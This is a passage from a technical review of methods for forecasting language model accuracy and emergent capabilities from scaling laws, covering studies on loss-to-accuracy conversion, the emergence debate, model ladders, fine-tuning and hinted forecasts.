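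The training examples came from public checkpoints of 144 runs, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. With 66 tasks, this gave 9,504 accuracy curves. During training, Hu and colleagues randomly deleted checkpoints from the curves so that the network would work with irregular or missing measurements.

Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu by giving it the first 20% of a new run and having it predict the accuracies over the rest. The new runs included other random seeds, a dataset that was not among the 24, the Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that isn't a pure transformer. NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, and its error was about four times as large on the unfamiliar model families as on new seeds. The comparison method, which fits an S-shaped curve for each task to convert average loss into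 accuracy, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though it was given the true later losses. NeuNeu's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6% of the actual results, close to the 80% it should contain. Given the start of two runs, NeuNeu picked the one with the better final accuracy 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

The comparison gives NeuNeu one advantage, because its inputs included the early accuracies of the run it was forecasting, while the S-shaped curves came only from the training runs. A version of NeuNeu that used only the accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped curves, and adding token probabilities produced the rest. Those probabilities came from a single checkpoint, so the network had no information about how the loss on a token had changed over training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much subset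 learning curves would add.

NeuNeu also can't replace a ladder, because it needs the first fifth of a run to forecast the rest. A developer could use it to decide whether to continue a run, but not to estimate, before training a much larger model, what that model would do. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks and note that tasks in which a model writes its own answer may scale differently.

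## Turning a projected loss into a projected behaviour

A loss forecast predicts how much probability a larger model will give to the correct next token, averaged over a subset. Developers and regulators usually want to know about behaviour, such as how often the model will get a sum right or write a working program. Converting the loss forecast into a forecast of behaviour takes a formula or a fitted curve, which adds its own errors.

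### The probability of an exact answer

Suppose the correct answer to a question has k tokens, and the model samples its answer, meaning that it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The chance of getting exactly this answer is the product of the probabilities of the k tokens. The probability of a token is e to the power of minus its loss, so an answer with a mean loss of L nats per token has the probability

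P = exp(−kL)

The table applies this to a subset of 20-token answers whose loss is 0.5 x^(-0.30). The fourth column assumes every answer has the same loss. The last column assumes half the answers have 0.2 times the mean loss and the other half have 1.8 times, so the subset's mean is unchanged.

| Scale x | Mean loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Correct 20-token answers, equal losses | Correct 20-token answers, unequal losses |
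|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 61% | 0.005% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.251 | 78% | 0.7% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.126 | 88% | 8% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 28% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 97% | 53% | 60% |

The loss halves with every tenfold increase in scale, but accuracy on equal answers stays near zero until x = 10 and then climbs to 53%. Someone who plotted only the accuracy would think the ability had appeared suddenly. A short test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model at x = 10 has about an even chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

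As with the mixed benchmarks described earlier, unequal losses make accuracy higher than the mean loss implies and make it rise more gradually. Putting a subset's mean loss into the formula therefore gives a lower bound on accuracy. A better forecast uses the loss on each answer, or an estimated difficulty for each question, as in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026).

The formula applies only to sampling. Many tests instead have the model always pick its most probable token. If every token in an answer had a loss of 0.5 nats, each would have a probability of 61%. Any token above 50% is the most probable one, so the model would get the whole answer right at x = 1, where sampling succeeds 0.005% of the time. But the model fails if even one correct token isn't its first choice, and whether there is such a token can't be determined from the mean loss.

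Long answers also magnify errors in the loss forecast. If the forecast is 0.02 nats per token too high, the predicted chance of a correct 20-token answer is too low by a factor of 1.5. For a 200-token answer, the factor is 55.

### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered examples of emergent abilities and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. Arithmetic, for example, improved suddenly at 68 billion parameters in Google's LaMDA but at a smaller size in GPT-3. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind, later did better than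 chance at 540 billion.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, can make steady improvement look like emergence. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that the loss improved with scale even while scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring method was an incomplete explanation, because some classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer, also showed sudden gains. They also couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the gains would come.

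Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric is the main cause of these abrupt improvements. They tested the exact-answer formula's predictions on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, the models improved abruptly when scored by exact match, but smoothly when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be changed to get the right answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

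They also found that two of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on the benchmark. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options, the sudden jumps disappeared.

Critics object that a smooth metric may not measure the ability anyone cares about. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 is only one token away from correct but wrong by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that token edit distance correlates poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task. Even a perfect forecast of edit distance would therefore help little in predicting how many words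 the model gets right.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against training loss instead of model size, and on each test, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of maths word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then rose. These thresholds remained when Du and colleagues changed the metric.

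The probability of the correct option on the exam questions had the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argued that this wasn't evidence of ability. Giving each of four options a probability of 25% yields a Brier score of 0.75, and the models' scores were no better than that until the loss passed the threshold. Before then, the models may have learned only to spread their guesses evenly. The 2.2-nat figure applies only to this text and tokenizer.

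The question format may explain part of the threshold. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that models can't reliably answer with the letter of the right option until they have several billion parameters. They instead computed each model's loss on the text of every option and took the option with the lowest loss per byte as its answer. This way, their model with 1.3 billion parameters got about 35% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on which guessing gives 25%. Small models can therefore have some of the knowledge a test measures and still score at chance. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on eight tests, including a reading test with a similar format.

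The exact-answer calculation shows that a smooth loss can produce a sudden rise in accuracy, but Wang and colleagues found that the loss on many individual tokens drops suddenly. For forecasting, it matters more whether the loss on the answers is already falling in the smaller models. If it is, a forecaster can extrapolate the loss and calculate when accuracy will rise. If it is flat, changing the metric won't help, and the forecaster needs other probes, such as fine-tuning or the hints used in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026).

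### From scale to task loss to accuracy

Projecting a multiple-choice score takes more than the loss on the correct answer, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4% and that of a wrong one from 1% to 5%, the loss on the right option falls from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, but the model now picks the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families. For about 90% of the questions in a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options. Converting to accuracy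 lowered the correlations further.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted the relation between loss and accuracy to data. Their method has two steps.

1. Predict the task loss from the number of parameters and training tokens with the Chinchilla law. The task loss is the loss on the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte.
2. Predict accuracy from the task loss with a sigmoid, which runs from the guessing level at high loss to a ceiling at low loss.

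"Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders" uses 16 small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The small models have 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The first step predicts a larger model's loss on a task from the small models' final losses. The second converts that loss to accuracy, using a curve fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models. Because these provided little data at the upper end of the curve, the fit includes an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones.

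The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter target on eight multiple-choice tests. The last two columns give the error of each step on its own, as a percentage of the true value. For the second step, Bhagia and colleagues used the target's actual loss.

| Test | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
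| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 13.3% | 4.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 7.0% | 7.6% |

The average error was 3.8 percentage points for this model and 4.2 for the larger one. For both models, the error on the first four tests was about 2 points or less. On ARC-Challenge, the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy, so the errors added up to more than 10 points. On Social IQa, the forecast was close because the two errors offset each other. An accurate final forecast is therefore weak evidence that both steps work.

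Bhagia and colleagues left out two other tests because accuracy on them didn't rise steadily in the small models. They also found that bad forecasts could be spotted early, because the error in the second step was larger for tests whose loss varied more over the last 10 checkpoints of the largest small model. The correlation was 0.82 across 10 tests.

Bhagia and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary text loss is less favourable to subset curves. When they replaced the task loss with the loss on general web text, the average error fell from 5.9% to 3.0% of the true accuracy for the smaller target model, and from 6.1% to 5.4% for the larger one. The web-text loss gave much better forecasts on ARC-Challenge but worse ones on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions than the other tests. The researchers kept the task loss because they cared most about MMLU. A loss measured on a small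 test is noisy, and this noise can outweigh the advantage of a more relevant subset.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, started from web-text loss and predicted the error rate, the share of wrong answers:

error(L) = ε − c exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate at very high loss, and c and γ set how quickly it falls. With ε = 1, c = 1 and γ equal to the number of tokens in the answer, the formula becomes the exact-answer formula. Gadre and colleagues instead fitted all three numbers to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the average error over 17 tests for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute to train as the six together. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value for one training dataset, 0.14% for a second and 2.94% for a third.

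Forecasts for single tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, they were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. The errors on different tests largely cancelled in the average. The 0.05% result was also fragile, because leaving the largest of the six models out of the fit raised the error to 10.6%. Gadre and colleagues averaged only the 17 of 46 tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This excluded the tests that small models failed completely, which are the hardest to forecast. A later section covers a reanalysis of all 46.

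Other studies support a fixed relation between loss and accuracy when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar capabilities even when their sizes and architectures differed, although on some tasks a lower loss didn't mean a higher score. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with 14 million to 600 million parameters fall on one loss-accuracy curve for every task it covers, whether they trained on repeated text or on paraphrases. A curve fitted to one data mix may not apply to another.

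A single loss may also be too little information to predict a benchmark score. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues described earlier, the S-shaped curves used the true later losses, so all of their error came from converting loss to score. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) predicted the score on each of 14 benchmarks by passing a weighted sum of the losses on more than 200 validation sets through a sigmoid. They reasoned that a test such as MMLU requires both knowledge and reasoning, and that losses on different texts measure the two. In their training runs with three model sizes, the largest model's improvement over the smallest was 2.4 times the middle model's on maths text and 4.3 times on knowledge text.

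The fit had a low error on all 14 benchmarks. This approach uses subset curves directly, but 200 weights per benchmark are a lot to estimate, especially when most of the data points are checkpoints rather than separate runs.

### Predicting one loss from another

A subset's loss is often noisier than the loss on general text, so a forecaster may prefer to extend the general curve and convert it into the subset's curve. If both curves are power laws with floors in the same scale x, with L₀ = E₀ + A₀x^(-a₀) for general text and L₁ = E₁ + A₁x^(-a₁) for the subset, eliminating x gives

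L₁ = E₁ + K (L₀ − E₀)^κ

where κ = a₁/a₀ and K = A₁/A₀^κ. This is a shifted power law. If κ is 1, halving the excess loss on general text also halves it on the subset. If κ is 0.8, it reduces the subset's excess loss by only 43%, but each further tenth of a nat off the general loss takes more off the subset's loss than the one before.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, tested this relation on 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 for each of six training datasets. They then trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using 20 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The fitted curves generally predicted these larger models' losses well.

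For models trained on web text and tested on multiple-choice questions, κ was usually below 1, so the loss on the questions fell faster as the general loss approached its floor. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggested that such questions resemble rare text that a model learns late. For models trained on web text and tested on code, κ was above 1, so further improvement on English lowered the loss on code less and less. These models' predicted floor on code was also well above that of models trained on code.

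A practical test simulated a developer with 88 runs on one dataset and only eight on a new one. The old scaling law, once converted, explained about 99% of the variation in loss across the full set of 88 runs on the new dataset. A new law fitted to the eight runs explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the dataset.

They also forecast the largest models' loss on four tests, using the training loss of a model of the same size trained on another dataset. The average errors were 1.6% on HellaSwag, 2.8% and 6.4% on two parts of MMLU, and 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Extrapolating a scaling law from the eight runs gave a larger error on all four, but a simple curve of loss against compute had a slightly smaller error on the second part of MMLU, 5.9% instead of 6.4%.

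The conversion requires estimates of both floors, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspected that bad estimates caused many of its failures. It also assumes that the subset's loss falls smoothly, which may not be true of a narrow subset. The result is still a loss, so forecasting accuracy also requires the second step of Bhagia and colleagues.

### Whether low loss on a domain's text means skill at its problems

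Loss on mathematics papers doesn't measure the ability to prove theorems. Most of the tokens in a paper are ordinary prose and notation, so the loss can fall a lot while the model still can't find the decisive step. The model also predicts each token from the author's preceding text, which is presumed correct, but when it solves a problem itself, it has to continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes.

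The estimate exp(−kL) can also be too low, because it is the chance of producing one particular wording and a problem can have many correct solutions. For a long proof, this chance is practically zero even if the model nearly always finds some valid proof.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They tested whether ranking the models by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text matched ranking them by benchmark score. The rank correlation averaged 0.36, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Loss on written solutions, with each token weighted by the probability a stronger model gave it, did no better, at 0.33.

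They then had each model read solutions written by stronger models and recorded 10 statistics at every token, such as whether the model's first choice matched the solution. Weighting the tokens in eight ways gave 80 measures. A combination of these, fitted to the scores on four benchmarks, ranked the models on the other two with a correlation of 0.81. The statistics therefore contain information about skill that the loss does not.

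However, this is not a fair test of forecasts from a ladder. The 18 models came from six families with different training methods, and Du and colleagues point out that losses are hard to compare across tokenizers. Some of the models used to choose the measures were also ranked, and a model that does well on four benchmarks is likely to do well on the other two.

The same problem occurs outside natural language. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) covers models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters. Their pretraining loss fell steadily with more data and larger models, but in some settings it did not predict performance on downstream tasks.

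A more direct approach measures success at generating answers. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecasts the chance that at least one of several attempts at a school maths problem is correct. In a backtest on the largest Pythia model, the fitted parameters were unstable until the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. By comparison, the 16 small models of Bhagia and colleagues together used about a thirtieth of the compute of the smaller of their target models.

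### Behaviour set after pretraining

The curves in this section describe a pretrained model, which continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of the responses they want and often use reinforcement learning to reward some responses over others. This later training largely determines whether the model refuses a dangerous request, admits that it doesn't know something or flatters the user. No subset of the pretraining text is a proxy for these behaviours. Two models with the same loss on chemistry papers could respond differently to a request for help with a poison if their developers trained them differently after pretraining.

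A forecaster also cannot assume that post-training has the same effect at every model size. Wei and colleagues describe a case in which instruction fine-tuning lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture, so the threshold was not a fixed property of the technique. Gadre and colleagues did not study post-training.

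One option is to give every model in the series the same post-training and plot the behaviour itself, such as the refusal rate, against scale. The forecast then holds only if the larger model gets that post-training too. Developers often change their fine-tuning data and reward signals between models, and those changes can't be predicted from a loss curve.

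## Finding where a new capability will appear

The methods above extend a curve that is already changing. Forecasting a new capability is harder because every model in the ladder scores at chance on the relevant test, and the loss on the relevant subset may be flat too. The forecaster has to name an ability that no current model has and estimate the scale at which it will appear. When these curves are flat, the forecaster can still look at how often the skill occurs in the training data, how much small models improve with help, and what changes inside a model before the ability appears.

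### When a curve gives warning

Suppose the loss on a subset will fall by 3 nats in total, along a sigmoid in the logarithm of scale. The ladder covers three decades, or factors of ten, so its largest run has 1,000 times the scale of its smallest. At the top of the ladder, the loss has fallen by

3σ(λ(3 − τ))

where τ is the learning time in decades above the smallest run, and λ is the steepness per decade. The table gives this fall for three learning times.

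| Steepness λ | Growth in scale over the middle 80% of the drop | Fall so far if τ = 4 | If τ = 5 | If τ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13-fold | 0.054 nats | 0.001 | less than 0.000001 |
| 2 | 160-fold | 0.358 | 0.054 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 25,000-fold | 0.807 | 0.358 | 0.054 |

Narrow transitions are much harder to locate in advance than broad ones. With a steepness of 4, drops centred at 5 and 7 decades produce losses that differ by only 0.001 nats at the top of the ladder, although the drops are a factor of 100 apart in scale. The loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs, so the forecaster would need about 1,600 runs at the largest scale to reduce the standard error to half that difference. With a steepness of 1, the difference is 0.3 nats, and one run is enough to see it.

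A flat curve limits how soon the drop can come. A sigmoid with steepness λ that falls by 3 nats in total has fallen by only 0.02 nats at 5/λ decades before its centre. If λ is 4 and the curve is still flat, the centre is at least 18 times the size of the largest run. If λ is 40, it may be only 1.3 times that size.

Even after the loss starts to drop, the early curve doesn't determine the scale at which the capability will appear. Early in the drop, the loss has fallen by roughly Δ e^(λ(x − τ)), where x is the base-10 logarithm of scale, τ is the centre of the drop, λ is its steepness and Δ is its full height. Doubling Δ and moving τ 0.69/λ decades later gives almost the same early curve. With λ = 1, that shift is a fivefold increase in scale. The ambiguity is smaller for a skill with a definite answer, such as addition, because the loss should end near zero, which roughly determines Δ.

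Some real transitions are very narrow. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct token on simple tasks, such as completing a repeated string. The probability stayed very low, then jumped between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. A jump between steps 20,000 and 21,000 spans 0.02 decades, which implies a steepness of about 200. These results were for single prompts, though, and prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

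Other capabilities look sudden only because researchers have tested few models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses scores on eight ordinary benchmarks to place 77 public models from 21 families on a common scale. With this many models, scores followed smooth sigmoids on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues could often forecast the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. The predictions they published in May 2024 also held up on models released by September, including one with 405 billion parameters.

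The method still needs some models above chance. On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff for the fit to make the test harder. The results show that a forecast can work when scores have only just begun to rise, but they don't help when scores haven't started rising.

### Forecasting from frequency

Under the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a language model that needs m examples to learn a skill will learn it after m/p training tokens, where p is the share of training tokens the skill helps predict.

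For example, suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn a skill that helps with one token in 100 million. The skill appears at 10,000 × 100 million = 1 trillion tokens. If the largest model in the ladder is trained on 16 billion tokens, it has seen only 160 examples, so the skill's loss curve is still flat. The forecaster can nevertheless use the rule to predict when the skill will appear, estimating m, the number of examples needed, from a related skill that models in the ladder did learn. If a skill that helps with one token in 100,000 appeared at 1 billion tokens, m is 10,000.

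If each of the two inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the skill could appear anywhere between 110 billion and 9 trillion tokens. The rule assumes that every skill needs the same number of examples, that skills don't depend on one another, and that the forecaster knows p.

The number of examples needed to learn a skill is not constant. In the 500-puzzle experiment, a puzzle ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn. If the same relation held in the earlier example, a skill 1,000 times rarer would take about 275 times as long to learn and would appear after about 275 billion tokens instead of 1 trillion.

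Larger models also need fewer examples. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters needed to see a passage about 64 times before it could recite much of it, a 3-billion model about 32 times, and an 8-billion model about 16. A forecaster who measured m on the smallest model would expect the largest to need four times as many repetitions as it did. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied a simple internal representation of a relation, such as the one between a country and its largest city. Within one model, the two names had to occur together about the same number of times throughout training for the representation to form, which supports the rule. But models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer occurrences than one with 1 billion.

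The number of presentations a model needs to memorise a sequence can also fall during training. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports this in models of up to 57 million parameters that memorised common and rare sequences. The models learned the rarer sequences later and needed fewer presentations to memorise them. Memorisation sped up over training, and larger models kept improving for longer.

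Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found an error in the opposite direction. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with five facts such as a birth city, and mixed them with web text in different proportions. Under the rule, halving the share of biographies should double the training needed. For a model with 70 million parameters, this was roughly true while biographies made up more than 40% of the data. Below 40%, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to shares of 30% and above. At 20%, it recalled almost nothing even after 512 billion tokens, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

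Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model lowers its average loss most by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. While the biographies are rare, that means storing more about ordinary web text, and repeating the biographies for longer doesn't change this. Once the biographies make up a large enough share of the training data, they become worth storing, and the model learns them quickly.

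Model size has a similar threshold. With the share fixed, the smallest models recalled almost nothing, and accuracy rose above 60% soon after the size passed a critical value. The validation loss also changed sharply, so the jump in accuracy was not only an effect of the scoring method. The thresholds also appeared in a reasoning task, which was to compute the slope of a line through two points. A series of small models may therefore give almost no information about what a larger model will learn from a rare kind of data.

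The critical share fell as a power law with model size, both for the invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia. A forecaster could therefore also raise a skill's share of the training data for small models, find the share at which each size begins to learn it, and extend the line to the size at which the critical share equals the natural one. The extrapolation would be long, because each biography accounted for about one token in 1.6 million at a 20% share, against one in 100 million for the skill in the example. The biographies were also random, so nothing else in the text could help a model learn them, whereas other text usually can help with a real skill.

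Dependence between skills can make a skill appear later or earlier than a forecast from its own frequency. If a skill that helps with one token in 100 million requires another that helps with one in a billion, the rule predicts that the rarer skill will appear at 10 trillion tokens, and the more common one can't appear before it. But if a model already has all the components of a skill, it may need far fewer than 10,000 examples to combine them. A forecast from frequency should therefore include the likely components of a skill as well as the skill itself.

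Even for facts, the share p can be hard to measure. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall across 16 models follows a sigmoid in model size and topic frequency. But the models' training data is not public, so the study estimated frequency from the number of scholarly works on each topic. The study is observational, so it cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of better data in newer models.

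For more abstract concepts, counting words may not work. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared the order in which models acquired concepts with how often their names occurred in Dolma, a public training corpus. The frequencies didn't predict the order. Concepts that the models kept improving on and concepts that they didn't acquire had almost the same average frequency. One reason may be that the names are often common English words with other meanings.

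Frequency is therefore most useful for ranking facts by when a model will learn them. For an ability, m/p gives at best a rough order of magnitude, and a forecaster should first check it on skills that models in the ladder have already learned.

### Fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data

Fine-tuning on examples of one task can reveal differences between models that all score at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that an ability appears at a smaller scale in fine-tuned models than in models given only a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning examples they used, the smaller the scale at which the ability appeared. They measured this effect with several amounts of data, then extrapolated back to predict the scale at which the ability would appear with the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

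They described scale by the pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they modelled accuracy as

accuracy = g + s · max(L* − L, 0)

where L is the pretraining loss, g is the accuracy before the ability appears, s is the slope afterwards, and L* is the emergence point. Accuracy is flat while the loss is above L* and rises in a straight line once it is below. The emergence law then describes how L* moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

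L*(D) = C + k (log D)^q

Suppose C = 1.70, k = 0.05 and q = 1, with natural logarithms. The ability appears at a pretraining loss of 2.05 nats with 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 1.93 with 100. Setting D to 5, for a prompt with five examples, gives 1.78. The forecaster can observe the first two points on small models, then use the ordinary scaling law to find which model will have a loss of 1.78.

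Snell and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They chose four benchmarks on which the smallest model's checkpoints scored near chance without fine-tuning, while the larger models improved by the end of training. They fitted the law only to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, giving more weight to the smaller amounts of fine-tuning data, often a few hundred examples. On all four benchmarks, the predicted emergence point was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

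They also removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast could succeed. The lead is the compute of the earliest model with the ability, divided by the compute of the best model used in the earliest successful forecast.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
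| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large error in scale. On a loss curve such as 1.5 + 2x^(-0.25), with x in billions of tokens, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats takes 2.4 times as many tokens, from 256 to 625 billion. A forecast could therefore count as successful with an error in scale as large as the whole lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, but on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded, which Snell and colleagues attribute to noise.

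They then made a real forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all solved less than 0.2% of them. The emergence law predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. Using the scaling law for these models, they estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no larger LLaMA 2 model, so the forecast has not been tested directly.

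It is not clear why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that pretraining would eventually have made, or bring out an ability the model already had. Snell and colleagues warn that it may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent over many steps. They tested only tasks for which someone had already written hundreds of examples with answers.

### Hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, a Stanford paper, starts from a similar idea but changes the test instead of the model. It makes each problem easier by giving the model part of the answer. Small models that score near zero on the original problems then get some of the easier versions right, and their scores follow a trend.

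They used three kinds of hint. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden. Logit mixing combines the scores that the model and a stronger model give to each possible next token. A number H sets the strength of the hint, and H = 0 is the original test.

Accuracy rose smoothly with both H and the scale of the model, and the researchers fitted the two together:

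accuracy = max(f, l + (u − l) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

In this formula, C is the logarithm of the compute, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and f is the score of a model that can't yet do the task. Because C and H are added together, a stronger hint has the same effect as more compute. If β₁ is 1.5 per factor of ten and β₂ is 3, showing a model half of the solution (H = 0.5) raises its score as much as training it with ten times the compute. To forecast a larger model, the researchers fit the formula to the small models' scores at all hint levels and then set H to 0.

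The main test used Delphi, a series of open models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Every model trained with less than 10^22 operations scored 2% or less without a hint. When the hint was the solution with half of its words masked, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. A forecast using logit mixing and only models trained with up to 10^20 operations came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% that a model trained with 10^23 operations actually scored. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 operations barely improved the forecast.

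The forecast's accuracy depended on repeated training runs. The researchers trained most model sizes with three seeds and averaged the results before fitting. Across nine choices of which models to include, the mean error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used only the original seed at each size.

They also tried truncation and masking on families of post-trained models, averaging the two forecasts. They tested on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Across the whole study, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. The ordinary curves sometimes failed badly because the small models gave them almost nothing to fit. Fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, for example, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% on AIME for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was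 off by 3 points.

These results have a selection problem. The researchers left out families in which every model scored zero on the original test, because they thought the forecast would be trivial. Those families would show whether the method predicts abilities that don't appear. In a real forecast, nobody knows in advance whether a larger model will score above zero, so the rate of false alarms matters as much as the accuracy on abilities that did appear.

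The method also needs correct solutions, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved. Truncation and masking only help a model that can use the solution. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored at most 12% with truncation, even when they saw the whole solution. When the researchers extrapolated more than tenfold, truncation and masking missed in opposite directions, so the average of the two forecasts was better than either. Logit mixing worked better for weak models, but it needs a strong teacher with the same tokenizer. The forecasts were poor when the teacher came from the same model family.

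Hints gave a much longer lead than fine-tuning in these tests, a factor of 1,000 in compute instead of two to four. But one study predicted a benchmark score, while the other predicted the loss at which the score starts to rise. Delphi was also the researchers' only model family designed as a ladder, with one data recipe throughout.

### Signs inside the model

If researchers know how a model performs a skill, they can watch for the parts of the mechanism that form first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction depends on an attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens the model uses. This head attends to the previous token, and it forms before the ability does.

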